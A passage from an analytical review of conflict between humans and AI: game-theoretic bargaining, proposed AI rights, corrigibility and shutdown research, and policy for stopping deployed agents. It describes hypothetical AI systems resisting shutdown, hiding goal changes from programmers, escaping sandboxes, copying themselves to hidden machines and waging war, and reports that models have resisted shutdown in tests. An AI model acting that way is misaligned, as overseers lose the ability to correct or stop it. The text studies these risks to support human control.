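The size of the rise matters much more. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 0.5, peace could be worth up to 6.4 to humanity, which is better than fighting. Fighting becomes the better choice if the chance rises above about 0.66. The speed of the rise matters too. If the chance rose from 0.3 to 0.8 in nine equal steps, the value of fighting would fall from 5 to 4 after the first period and by less than 1 after each later one. The AI could make up for each loss by leaving humanity the whole stakes for that period, so the two sides could keep the peace. Goldstein cites a later paper in which Fearon also concludes that rational parties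 may be able to bargain through a continuous shift in power. Sudden shifts are more likely to lead to violence. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq could use it to build a weapon.

Goldstein expects AI to gain power for three reasons: developers can make systems more accurate by using more data and computing power, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AI may increasingly improve AI. The first reason implies a fairly predictable rise, which is the kind that bargaining can handle. A sudden jump on one test also need not mean a sudden jump in the chance of winning a war, which depends on many abilities and on physical equipment. But even steady improvement in AI would be fast compared with the years states take to build a railway or an army, so the shift in power is the best-supported part of Goldstein's case.

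People have some influence over an AI system's chance of winning, which depends on its abilities, how many computers run it, and which networks and machines people connect it to. Goldstein proposes limiting the growth of capabilities and ruling out self-improvement, which would remove the main motive for a preventive war. While an AI is still weak, a "preventive war" may amount to switching off a program. The case for preventive war is then a reason to switch it off early, while resistance would be harmless.

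Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein gives the example of a right for AI systems to improve themselves, since even a limited right would make them somewhat stronger. He also discusses an agreement that people can switch the AI off, which would shift power toward humanity. Suppose that accepting an off-switch would permanently reduce the AI's chance of winning from 0.3 to zero. A war at the start is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2 to the AI. If it accepted the switch, it could get at most the first period's stakes, or 1, because humanity would have no reason to give it anything afterwards. The AI would therefore rather fight, so people would do better to install the switch before a system has any real chance of resisting than to negotiate for one later.

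AI systems might be able to make credible promises more easily than states can. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that developers could retrain a system to keep a commitment and use tools for reading its inner workings to confirm that it will. But the paper models bargaining between two AI systems, and assumes that their commitments are fully credible and that neither has private information. Humans and AI could not rely on either assumption. A government also has no comparable inner workings it could reveal to prove its good faith. Binding commitments can even cause a fight, if one side commits to demanding 50% of a resource and the other 70%.

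### Keeping a war limited

If war broke out, the two sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein models their choice as a simple game. If both hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both wage total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, holding back is worthwhile for a side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

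States often get this reassurance from what the economist Thomas Schelling called focal points, choices that everyone expects because they stand out. People trying to name the same positive number without talking tend to pick 1. In war, a coastline can be an obvious place to stop, and so is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. These limits work best when both sides have something similar to lose. For example, an army can spare the enemy's cities in the hope that the enemy will spare its own.

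Goldstein points out that an AI might have no civilians or cities, so people would have little to offer in return for the safety of their own. Its data centres might even be inside human cities. He fears that such a war would become total. An AI trained on human writing could recognise the usual limits on war, such as coastlines and the Geneva conventions, but it would have less reason to respect them.

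An AI would probably have some reason to settle a conflict peacefully, because it would need chips and electricity. In 1955 the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that hostile states publish price lists for the damage they might do each other, and Goldstein suggests matching each human city with a cluster of computers in the same way. This could work only if people knew where the AI's computers were and the AI could not quickly move elsewhere. Goldstein also suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. This would create a clear border, but it would also give a misaligned system a base that people had promised not to attack.

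### Giving AI systems a stake in peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, look for a legal solution to the commitment problem. They start from current law, under which an AI system is property that its owner can delete or retrain at will, with the support of the courts and police. A misaligned system can therefore expect people to shut it down, and they can expect it to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent this situation with the following payoffs, listing the AI's first and humanity's second.

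| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

A human attack includes shutting the AI down or changing its goals. Whatever the other side does, each side gets more by attacking, so both attack and each ends up with 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers are arbitrary, but their order matters. If the AI still needed people to run its power stations, attacking peaceful humans might be worth less than 3,000 to it. It would then do best to ignore them, as long as it expected them to ignore it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could fit the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

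"AI Rights for Human Safety" argues that threatening an AI with legal punishment would not help, because the AI already expects people to destroy it if they can. A right not to be deleted would prevent conflict only for some payoffs. In the paper's example, people still make the AI work for them, but treat it well enough that it gets 1,500 by obeying and would get only 1,000 by attacking. Humans get 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it attacking, which would leave them with less than 2,999. They would then do better to leave it alone, and an AI that expected this would attack. Humans would also have to give something up every day to respect such a right, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would do so for long.

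Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to be able to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Companies already have these rights without being human. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without an enforceable contract, each side would be tempted to take what the other offered and give nothing in return. A court removes that temptation by making whoever breaks the contract pay damages.

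| What happens in one trade | Payoffs without contracts | Payoffs with contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side delivers | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one side delivers | 5 for the cheat, 0 for the other | 2 each |
| Both sides deliver | 3 each | 3 each |

Advocates of peace through trade admit that a contract not to go to war would be worthless, because the winner could destroy the court. They rely instead on many small trades. In their example, a successful attack brings 5,000 once and ends all trade. Honest trade brings 3 each time, but after 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. If both expect trade to continue for at least that long, neither gains by attacking.

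The result depends on how much each side discounts the future, that is, how much less it values later gains than present ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only up to a point. If each exchange is worth a fraction δ of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one exchange a day, peace would fail if either side discounted the future by more than about 20% a year, or thought the other was that likely to attack in a given year. Larger or more frequent trades would make peace easier to keep.

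In their game, an attacker also ends up with 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. In reality it might keep those earnings, and then only the prospect of future trade would restrain it. A long history of honest trade would not protect people from an AI that expected to stop needing them next year. Salib and Goldstein do specify that trade must have no known end, but this condition is harder to meet than one would expect from the figure of 1,667.

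Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to use the law to signal early that they intend to cooperate. Granting rights to AI systems that people could exploit instead is a more believable signal than a promise, because people give something up by doing it.

Trade could also reduce the motive for a preventive war. In the ten-period example, peace was worth at most 3.7 to humanity, while fighting was worth 5. If peaceful trade added more than 0.13 to the stakes in every period, and humanity got all of the gain, peace could be worth more than 5. That is a small addition, but a stronger AI would probably demand most of it.

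Some evidence suggests that trade makes violence among humans less likely. Salib and Goldstein cite research on Indian cities, where a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims is associated with less religious conflict today. In an experiment in Israel, people given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these studies need the same things to live and cannot copy themselves, so the findings may not apply to AIs. Even among humans, trade does not always prevent war. Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

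Salib and Goldstein's proposal would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because programs are so easy to copy that AI systems could soon far outnumber people. They also oppose a right to self-improvement, which could shift power suddenly, and a right to comprehensive privacy, which would make an AI's strength harder to judge. They take no firm view on whether AI systems should vote. In his own paper, Goldstein suggests citizenship or a democratic AI state as a possible route to peace, because democracies rarely fight each other. Voting rights would be dangerous without a strict limit on copying, because a system could make enough copies of itself to win any election.

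### An AI that does not need to trade

All these arguments concern an AI that could lose a war or would suffer heavy losses in winning one. An AI that had a 99% chance of winning, and would lose only 1% of the value of the stakes by fighting, would want at least 98% of the stakes in any settlement. Fearon's model still contains a bargain in this case, but humanity would get almost nothing from it. Goldstein excludes such systems from his analysis and compares them to people who step on anthills. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would not restrain an AI this strong, because it could take what it wanted.

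They reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful to reach this point. It would need to defeat humanity with almost no losses, before people could destroy the resources it was fighting for. It would also have to gain nothing from human work, and an AI could still gain from that work even if it were better than people at every task. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost earnings. In the same way, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers so that it could use all its chips for more valuable work.

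Comparative advantage means that an AI can do better by trading with people than by leaving them alone. Salib and Goldstein recognise that this argument fails if the AI is short of something people need to live. An AI short of electricity, for example, would do better to take the whole supply than to leave any for humans, and the same could apply to land. Comparative advantage also does not show that trading with people is better than seizing what they own. That depends on whether people could inflict large losses on an AI that tried.

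Salib and Goldstein argue that peace depends on relative strength, so people cannot rely on contracts alone. They therefore suggest investing in human defences as AI improves. An off-switch that worked only some of the time could still deter an attack, and so could a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if humanity fell. The second idea would require people to build a weapon against their own industry and keep it from going off by accident.

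### Whether rights would help AI take over

An AI with property could buy more computers, pay people to work for it or invest in weapons. Salib and Goldstein admit that rights could make matters worse in one case. A system that could threaten humanity, but still had reason to cooperate, might use its wealth to become so strong that it no longer had one. People would then face a war that they might have won earlier but no longer could.

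They answer that without AI rights this war would come anyway, and sooner. They would also attach duties to the rights. AI systems would be barred from improving themselves without human supervision and from spending money on weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped a system escape control, because it might cause no immediate harm. An AI that owned nothing would have nothing to lose by breaking the rules, so the rights would make the duties easier to enforce.

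The reply relies heavily on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without rights. Suppose instead that its probability is 20% and that humans would lose half the time, so the risk of defeat is 10%. If rights cut the probability of conflict to 12% but let the AI become strong enough to win 90% of the time, the risk of defeat rises to 10.8%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a policy can make war less likely and still leave humanity less safe. Carlsmith's estimate that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, even under present arrangements, makes granting rights a less attractive gamble than it looks in a game where both sides always attack.

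AI systems that own property could also gain control without a war. If they worked around the clock and saved most of their income, they might eventually own most of the economy, and these legal purchases could permanently disempower people. Salib and Goldstein expect that humans would unite to withdraw the AI systems' rights after a violent attack. People would find it harder to agree on this if there had been no violence and their jobs depended on AI-owned firms.

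Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AI systems rights too early than too late, because they think people could still control weak systems that had them. But they concede that it may be hard to tell when systems are about to become strong enough to pose a serious threat. A small trial with systems that people can reliably shut down, with a cap on what they may own, would test the idea without giving up much control, though it would not show how a much stronger system would behave.

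### Who would keep the bargain

A bargain is useful only if somebody can hold each side to it. If an AI signs a contract and then copies itself a thousand times, a court has to decide which copies must fulfill it. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to tell one AI from another, though they suggest treating copies as one actor if they share goals and coordinate with each other. A promise from that actor would not bind an AI from another developer.

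Goldstein describes how AI systems could organise themselves by voting online, pooling digital money and using cyberattacks to punish members who broke the rules. They might later raise taxes and run a police force. Such an organisation could enforce a peace agreement on its members, but it would also be a far more dangerous enemy. Goldstein also suggests building AI systems in many different ways so that they find it hard to act together. The better this works, the less able they would be to enforce a peace agreement among themselves. Preventing AI systems from organising still seems safer as long as humans can control them individually.

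Humanity also consists of many parties. One company might delete a system whose contracts the government had promised to protect, or the next government might tax away everything the system owned. Salib and Goldstein reply that courts already enforce the contracts of foreign companies, which cannot vote, and that few governments tax such companies into ruin, because doing so would lose them the benefits of trade. They also expect judges and police to follow a written law, which could coordinate many people. This is a reasonable answer for one country with reliable courts, but an AI could be running in dozens of countries, some of which might not recognise its rights.

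Contracts would also be harder to enforce against an AI than against a company. A court can act against a company through its bank accounts, buildings and directors. To enforce a judgment against an AI, people would have to find its computers and money and be able to cut it off from both. No contract could be enforced against a rogue AI that had copied itself to hidden machines, so giving AIs rights could supplement the power to shut them down but not replace it.

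Some dangerous systems might be unable to bargain. A program could cause a disaster by following a faulty goal without considering what people would offer it to stop. The electricity-bidding agents described earlier would drain the grid, and people would have no one to negotiate with. People would have to stop systems like these without their agreement.

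## Building systems that accept being switched off

People would not need to bargain with a dangerous system if it let them switch it off. But a system with almost any goal has a reason to stay on, which is an example of instrumental convergence. In Stuart Russell's example, a machine can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading AI models have already resisted shutdown in artificial tests.

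A system has a similar reason to protect its goal from change. If it maximises profit, it will judge a plan to give it a different goal by how much profit would result. It might understand that its programmers had meant something else, but this would only give it a reason to hide the difference from them.

### What corrigibility requires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets four conditions for a corrigible system. The system must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably help them do so. It must not deceive or manipulate them. It must repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds other systems.

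Soares and colleagues would rather build a system that has no incentive to mislead its programmers than one that loses points whenever it deceives someone or blocks its off-switch. They argue that a system with such a penalty would still gain from misleading its programmers, so it would look for methods that the penalty's definition of deception happened to miss.

To make the problem precise, they reduce it to a single shutdown button. An agent with such a button should

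- shut down when someone presses it,
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it,
- not press it or cause others to press it,
- build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, and
- otherwise pursue its normal goal as well as it can.

An agent that tries to get itself shut down could be dangerous, because if it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might do something terrible to make people press it.

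Simple programs meet all these requirements because they cannot interfere with the shutdown button. The requirements become hard to meet once an agent is capable enough to disable the shutdown code, talk its programmers out of using it, or build a successor without a button.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. But a very intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it has nothing to gain by interfering.

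Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 points from its normal work, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press its shutdown button. It could trick its programmers to cut this chance to 10%, but its work would then earn only 90 points. If shutting down earns the agent 20 points, it can expect 60 points without the trick and 83 with it. If shutting down earns 200 points, the agent will want people to press the button. It can expect 150 points if it leaves them alone and 189 if it gives up the same 10 points of work to raise the chance to 90%. The agent gains nothing from either trick only if shutting down earns about 100 points.

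No fixed number of points would stay right for long. If the agent won a lottery and could then expect 1,000 points from carrying on, it would again have a reason to protect itself. Soares and colleagues therefore study a version that recalculates the compensation. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores U<sub>N</sub>, the points for its normal goal. If somebody does, it scores U<sub>S</sub> + f(a), where U<sub>S</sub> rewards shutting down properly, a is the action the agent took beforehand, and

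f(a) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press, a] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | press, a]

The first term adds the score the agent would have expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the score it expects from shutting down. Its expected total is then the same whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any normal work to change the odds of a press. After a press, nothing it does can alter f(a), so it scores highest by shutting down properly.

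The method fails when the agent builds other systems. Before anyone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody ever would. Suppose it is writing software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Including a stop command would lower its score for normal work by one point, while leaving it out would lower its score on the shutdown scale by a million. The agent leaves it out because f(a) offsets the million-point loss. This matters because *Human Control* (2023) defines a system as shut down only if any subagents it created have shut down too.

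The agent can also have an incentive to cause its own shutdown. Suppose it will get 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U<sub>N</sub> | no press] rises to 10. The agent builds the arm, although this does nothing to make heads more likely. In a larger setting, the same agent might take extreme gambles and arrange to be shut down after every outcome but the best.

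The details of the compensation also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, in which a system that shuts down receives whatever it would expect once it has reached the point where people can press the button. The system can still have a reason to avoid reaching that point.

Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about cause and effect might fix the coin problem, but they found the problem of successor systems harder. They also conceded that shutting down is difficult to define. An AI that immediately lets go of a crane's controls may kill someone, while one that first dismantles everything it has built may need to run for days.

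Later theory has not settled the matter. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five requirements in every environment of a class that includes some where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that it meets every requirement except the one about successors, and adds an extension for that one. These results need not conflict, since a goal can work in many environments without working in every environment of the class.

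### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a press of the off switch as information, whereas utility indifference treats it as meaningless. In the paper, a robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. If the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the action was probably bad.

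Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the person, and the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to +10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always judged correctly, they would stop the action whenever it was bad, so deferring to them would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Real people make mistakes. If this person errs 30% of the time, a good action goes ahead with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.3. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.8. This still beats the alternatives, so the robot defers. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it no longer defers.

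| Robot's choice | Value at a 0.6 chance of +10 | Value at a 0.95 chance of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time | 1.8 | 6.35 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure a robot's incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of its best alternative. With the fallible person, this incentive falls from 1.8 to −2.15, so the confident robot disables the switch. They prove that the incentive is never negative if the person is perfectly rational, and is positive if the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad.

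A robot's tolerance for human error shrinks quickly as its confidence grows. With these stakes, it defers to a person who errs 30% of the time only if it is less than about 82% sure. When it is 95% sure, it defers only to someone who errs less than about 9.5% of the time, and at 99% the limit is about 2%. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

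The danger is that a robot will be confident and wrong, and so ignore the off switch when it is needed. Suppose the true chance of a good result is 0.6, but the robot believes it is 0.95. It acts without asking, expecting the person to gain 8.5, but the person loses 2 on average. Deferring would have brought an average gain of 1.8. But a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them, so developers would have to get its confidence about right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes a fine balance between the robot's uncertainty and the person's rationality.

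Giving the overseer better information may make an AI defer less. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a person and an AI who each know things the other does not. In this model, giving either of them more information can increase or reduce the AI's deference, even under idealised assumptions.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list other limits of their game. It has only one decision, and the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. With other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the person. Soares and colleagues had already described how uncertainty can fail as a safeguard without this aim. An AI built to maximise people's internal satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find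 out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems that do not depend on a particular formula for an agent's goal. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed. The agent's choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed.

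According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers what will happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. The second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. Even if it valued a short run and a long run equally, a slight improvement to the long run would make it prefer the long run. According to the third theorem, agents that care about later results will accept worse results now to influence whether someone presses the button later. Patience makes agents good at long projects, but it also makes them willing to give up more for this influence.

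The theorems apply only to agents that meet certain conditions, such as having consistent preferences and being able to think at least one step ahead. Thornley uses these conditions as a guide, since a safe agent would have to break at least one of them. One condition is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampers with the button. Developers could try to train an aversion to tampering, but Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, doubts that they could rely on it. Avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not, and the difference depends on complicated human preferences.

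In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the first theorem leaves out the most important event, a person asking the agent to stop. The request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares at all about what people want also has a reason to honour the request for its own sake. The theorem leads to catastrophe only if we assume that the agent hardly cares about human wishes, even when people state them emphatically.

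Thorstad makes a similar objection to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár, which extends the work on power-seeking by Turner and colleagues. The theorem assumes that a trained agent is equally likely to have learned any reward function that fits its training. In some new situations, most of those functions would reward avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that real systems apply what they have learned to new cases, so a model that would not steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

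Thorstad is right that neither theorem shows that resistance is likely. But the agent that went to the coin's old place had also carried over a lesson, and that lesson was wrong. Developers would want a safeguard for systems that turn out not to care what people ask. Thornley offers his proposal as a "third line of defence" for such systems, after training systems to do what people want and training them to be averse to resisting shutdown.

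### Incomplete preferences

All the theorems assume that an agent's preferences are complete, so that any lack of preference between two options disappears once one of them improves. People's preferences are often incomplete. In Thornley's example, someone has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and may still have none after the mint is made better by adding chocolate chips.

Thornley wants to train agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent might prefer to earn more money before a shutdown at noon, and likewise before a shutdown at midnight. But no amount of money would make it prefer the midnight shutdown to the noon one. Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random.

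In practice, an agent is rarely certain when a shutdown will come. Thornley proves that under some further conditions, his agent maximises the sum of its expected scores for each run length, ignoring how likely each length is. Suppose an agent earns 5 points if the shutdown comes early and 10 if it comes late, and each is equally likely. It could give up 1 point to block the button, which would raise the chance of a late shutdown to 90%. An ordinary agent would block the button, because that raises its expected score from 7.5 to 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.5. Thornley's agent compares 5 + 10 = 15 with 4 + 9 = 13 and leaves the button alone. This works even if it earns its points for something nobody wants, such as making paperclips.

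Ignoring probabilities can also lead to bad choices. *Corrigibility Transformation* criticises the proposal for treating a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. In the example, suppose an early shutdown is now 99.9% certain and the agent could put off all its work, scoring 0 points if the shutdown comes early and 20 if it comes late. These add up to 20, which is more than 15, so the agent does nothing useful before a shutdown that is almost sure to come.

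Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could trade its way to a loss. It might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, and then pistachio for plain mint, without making a trade it disliked, even though it prefers mint with the chips. To avoid this, it might complete its preferences and start to care about shutdown. Thornley answers that it could instead make a plan and stick to it. Some philosophers call this irrational, but it is certainly possible.

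Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, have tested whether training can produce such agents. Their agents moved around grids of at most five squares by five, collecting coins before a shutdown that they could delay by stepping on a button. Each agent played the same grid 32 times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, its reward for the coins was multiplied by

0.9<sup>a − (i − 1)/k</sup>

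Here k is the number of run lengths available and a is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current one. With two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run twice gets 0.9 times the normal reward if it chooses it again in round three, and 1.11 times if it switches. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random and then collect as much reward as it can.

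On 200 test grids with new layouts, agents trained with two standard algorithms collected 74% and 75% of the coin value available for the length they had chosen, 11% and 18% better than agents trained with ordinary rewards. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 for randomness, where an even split between two lengths scores 1. An agent that picks the same length nearly four times in five would score about the same. A language model trained on written descriptions of such grids did better, scoring 1.0 for collecting coins and 0.96 for randomness.

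Cullen and colleagues call their results early evidence and want to test the method in larger, more realistic environments. The language model only had to pick one of five lettered answers, so its choices are weak evidence of what a capable agent would do if it could really copy itself to another computer.

Thorstad objects to the reward that Thornley's agent gives up. In one grid, an agent can run for two steps or extend its run to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to extend the run, while Thornley's does so only half the time, and would do the same even if the longer run offered a thousand times as many coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, but an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference they are trying to remove. The loss seems tolerable where people decide how long a system runs, and much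 worse where the system has to keep itself going, as a space probe does.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats Thornley's idea and the off-switch game as complementary. It models shutdown as a game in which the AI tries to satisfy human preferences, and argues that a safe system needs both uncertainty and incomplete preferences.

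### Shutdown as the goal

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, discusses giving an AI the main goal of being shut down. Earlier researchers had explored this idea. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent from 2016 that received zero reward in a shutdown state and negative rewards everywhere else. It shut down as soon as it could, which was fairly safe but not very useful.

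Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the AI useful by making shutdown hard to reach. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, or closed computing environments. The outer sandbox is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any AI with a worrying ability can break out of it. A simple shutdown button sits just outside the inner sandbox. An AI that can't break out falls back on its second goal, helping its users.

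Developers worried that an AI could gain unrestricted internet access could set up a public web page that shuts the AI down if it visits, and tell the AI about the page. To guard against manipulation, they could open the inner sandbox to any AI that solves puzzles about what people think and want. The puzzles would have to be easier than manipulating a real person. An AI that wants to be shut down would try to set off these tripwires, whereas other AIs might try to avoid them.

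Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous AI, and acknowledges that it assumes a lot. For every dangerous ability, there must be a way out of the inner sandbox that requires less strength. Developers must test an AI that is strong enough to get out but not yet dangerous. That AI must leave and press the button at once, and people must then stop building stronger systems. Suppose an AI can escape the inner sandbox at strength 6 and becomes dangerous at strength 8. A developer testing at 5, 7 and 9 would get a warning at 7, but one that jumped from 5 to 9 would get none.

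The last assumption may be the weakest. A company whose product keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again, until the AI is dangerous and still can't reach the button. The opposite problem could arise if an AI worked well for years and people came to depend on it, and it then escaped the sandbox and switched itself off. Conitzer also warns that training may produce a system that only appears to want shutdown.

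Soares and colleagues warned that an AI seeking shutdown might threaten or harm people to make them press the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown seeking AI*, consider this less serious than it sounds, partly because an AI with access to its own button can push it. An AI still in the inner sandbox has no button, so the puzzles must be easy enough for it to get out before it becomes good at manipulating people.

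### Who holds the switch

Soares and colleagues define corrigibility in relation to a system's programmers. If their research fully succeeded, the programmers could stop or change the system at will, but other people might not be able to. A developer that wanted to rig an election or seize a government would find a corrigible system more useful than one that might refuse. Human conspirators need soldiers and officials, some of whom may disobey or talk. A fully obedient system would remove much of that protection, and the fault would lie with its owners rather than its training. Conitzer says that making shutdown work does not determine who controls advanced AI or how it affects society.

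Separating the power to stop a system from the power to redirect it would help. A developer needs to be able to change a faulty system, but a court, a regulator or a foreign government may only need to be able to stop it. If several independent bodies could each stop the system, and most of them had to approve any change to its goals, no single body could easily turn it against the others. Legal duties to maintain an off-switch could support this arrangement, but only if someone other than the developer can use the switch.

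Giving more bodies the power to switch a system off on their own makes unnecessary stops more common. Suppose five bodies each fail to order a necessary stop 20% of the time, and each order an unnecessary one in 2% of years. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss a necessary stop only about 0.03% of the time, but at least one will order an unnecessary stop in nearly 10% of years. In the off-switch game, unnecessary stops give a confident system a reason to disable the switch. Shared control would therefore be safer with a system that accepts shutdown whether or not it trusts the judgement of the people ordering it. Utility indifference and Thornley's proposal are both meant to produce such a system, but nobody has yet shown that either works in a system capable of resisting.

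## Keeping the power to shut down deployed systems

Nobody yet knows how to build a capable system that reliably accepts being switched off, so people also need ways to stop one that doesn't cooperate. A company may be able to stop a service it runs, and a government may be able to order it to. Someone may also have to stop copies outside the company's control, because a thief took the model weights or the developer published them.

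As of December 2026, any company can prepare to stop its own service, and the European Union can order a developer to take a model off its market. The United States has no law written for this purpose, and nobody has a reliable way to stop every copy of a model once its weights are outside the company's control.

### Stopping one's own service

An AI agent is usually an ordinary program that sends text to a model, often on another company's servers, and carries out the steps the model returns. Its operator can stop it by ending the program, withdrawing its passwords, blocking its network connection or cutting its link to the model. Cutting the link stops the agent from planning anything new, but a bank transfer it has already started may still go through.

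In August 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, these organisations should be able to stop agents' autonomous activity immediately, including by cutting off their access to the network and the model. They should also monitor riskier agents in real time and name someone responsible for them.

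Much of the NCSC's advice concerns preparations, such as limiting an agent's network access. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes the NCSC's four levels of access. At level 1 an agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs the model. At level 4 the model runs inside the agent's sandbox, and the agent can reach nothing outside it. An operator that stops a level 1 agent may still have to search many other computers for anything the agent left running. The NCSC recommends denying all access by default and allowing only what the task requires.

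Each agent should also have its own account, preferably with credentials that expire quickly. The operator can then switch off one agent without stopping the others, and an agent loses access if nobody renews its credentials. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that operators should make it easy for outsiders to identify whose agent is contacting them, which would let a victim know which company to call.

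An operator can test its preparations with an unannounced drill, measuring the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action. An agent that performs two actions a second will perform 1,200 more if stopping it takes ten minutes, but only 20 if stopping it takes ten seconds. The drill should also cover a failure of the normal stop command, since the NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them. A switch that depends on the same computers and passwords as the agent could fail when the operator needs it.

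The NCSC's advice is not binding, and it helps only the organisation that follows it. A bank can stop its own agents, and the developer that hosts the model can cut off every customer at once, but neither can stop a copy running on someone else's computer.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems and let the federal government order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it.

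The bill applies to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an online or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. It exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

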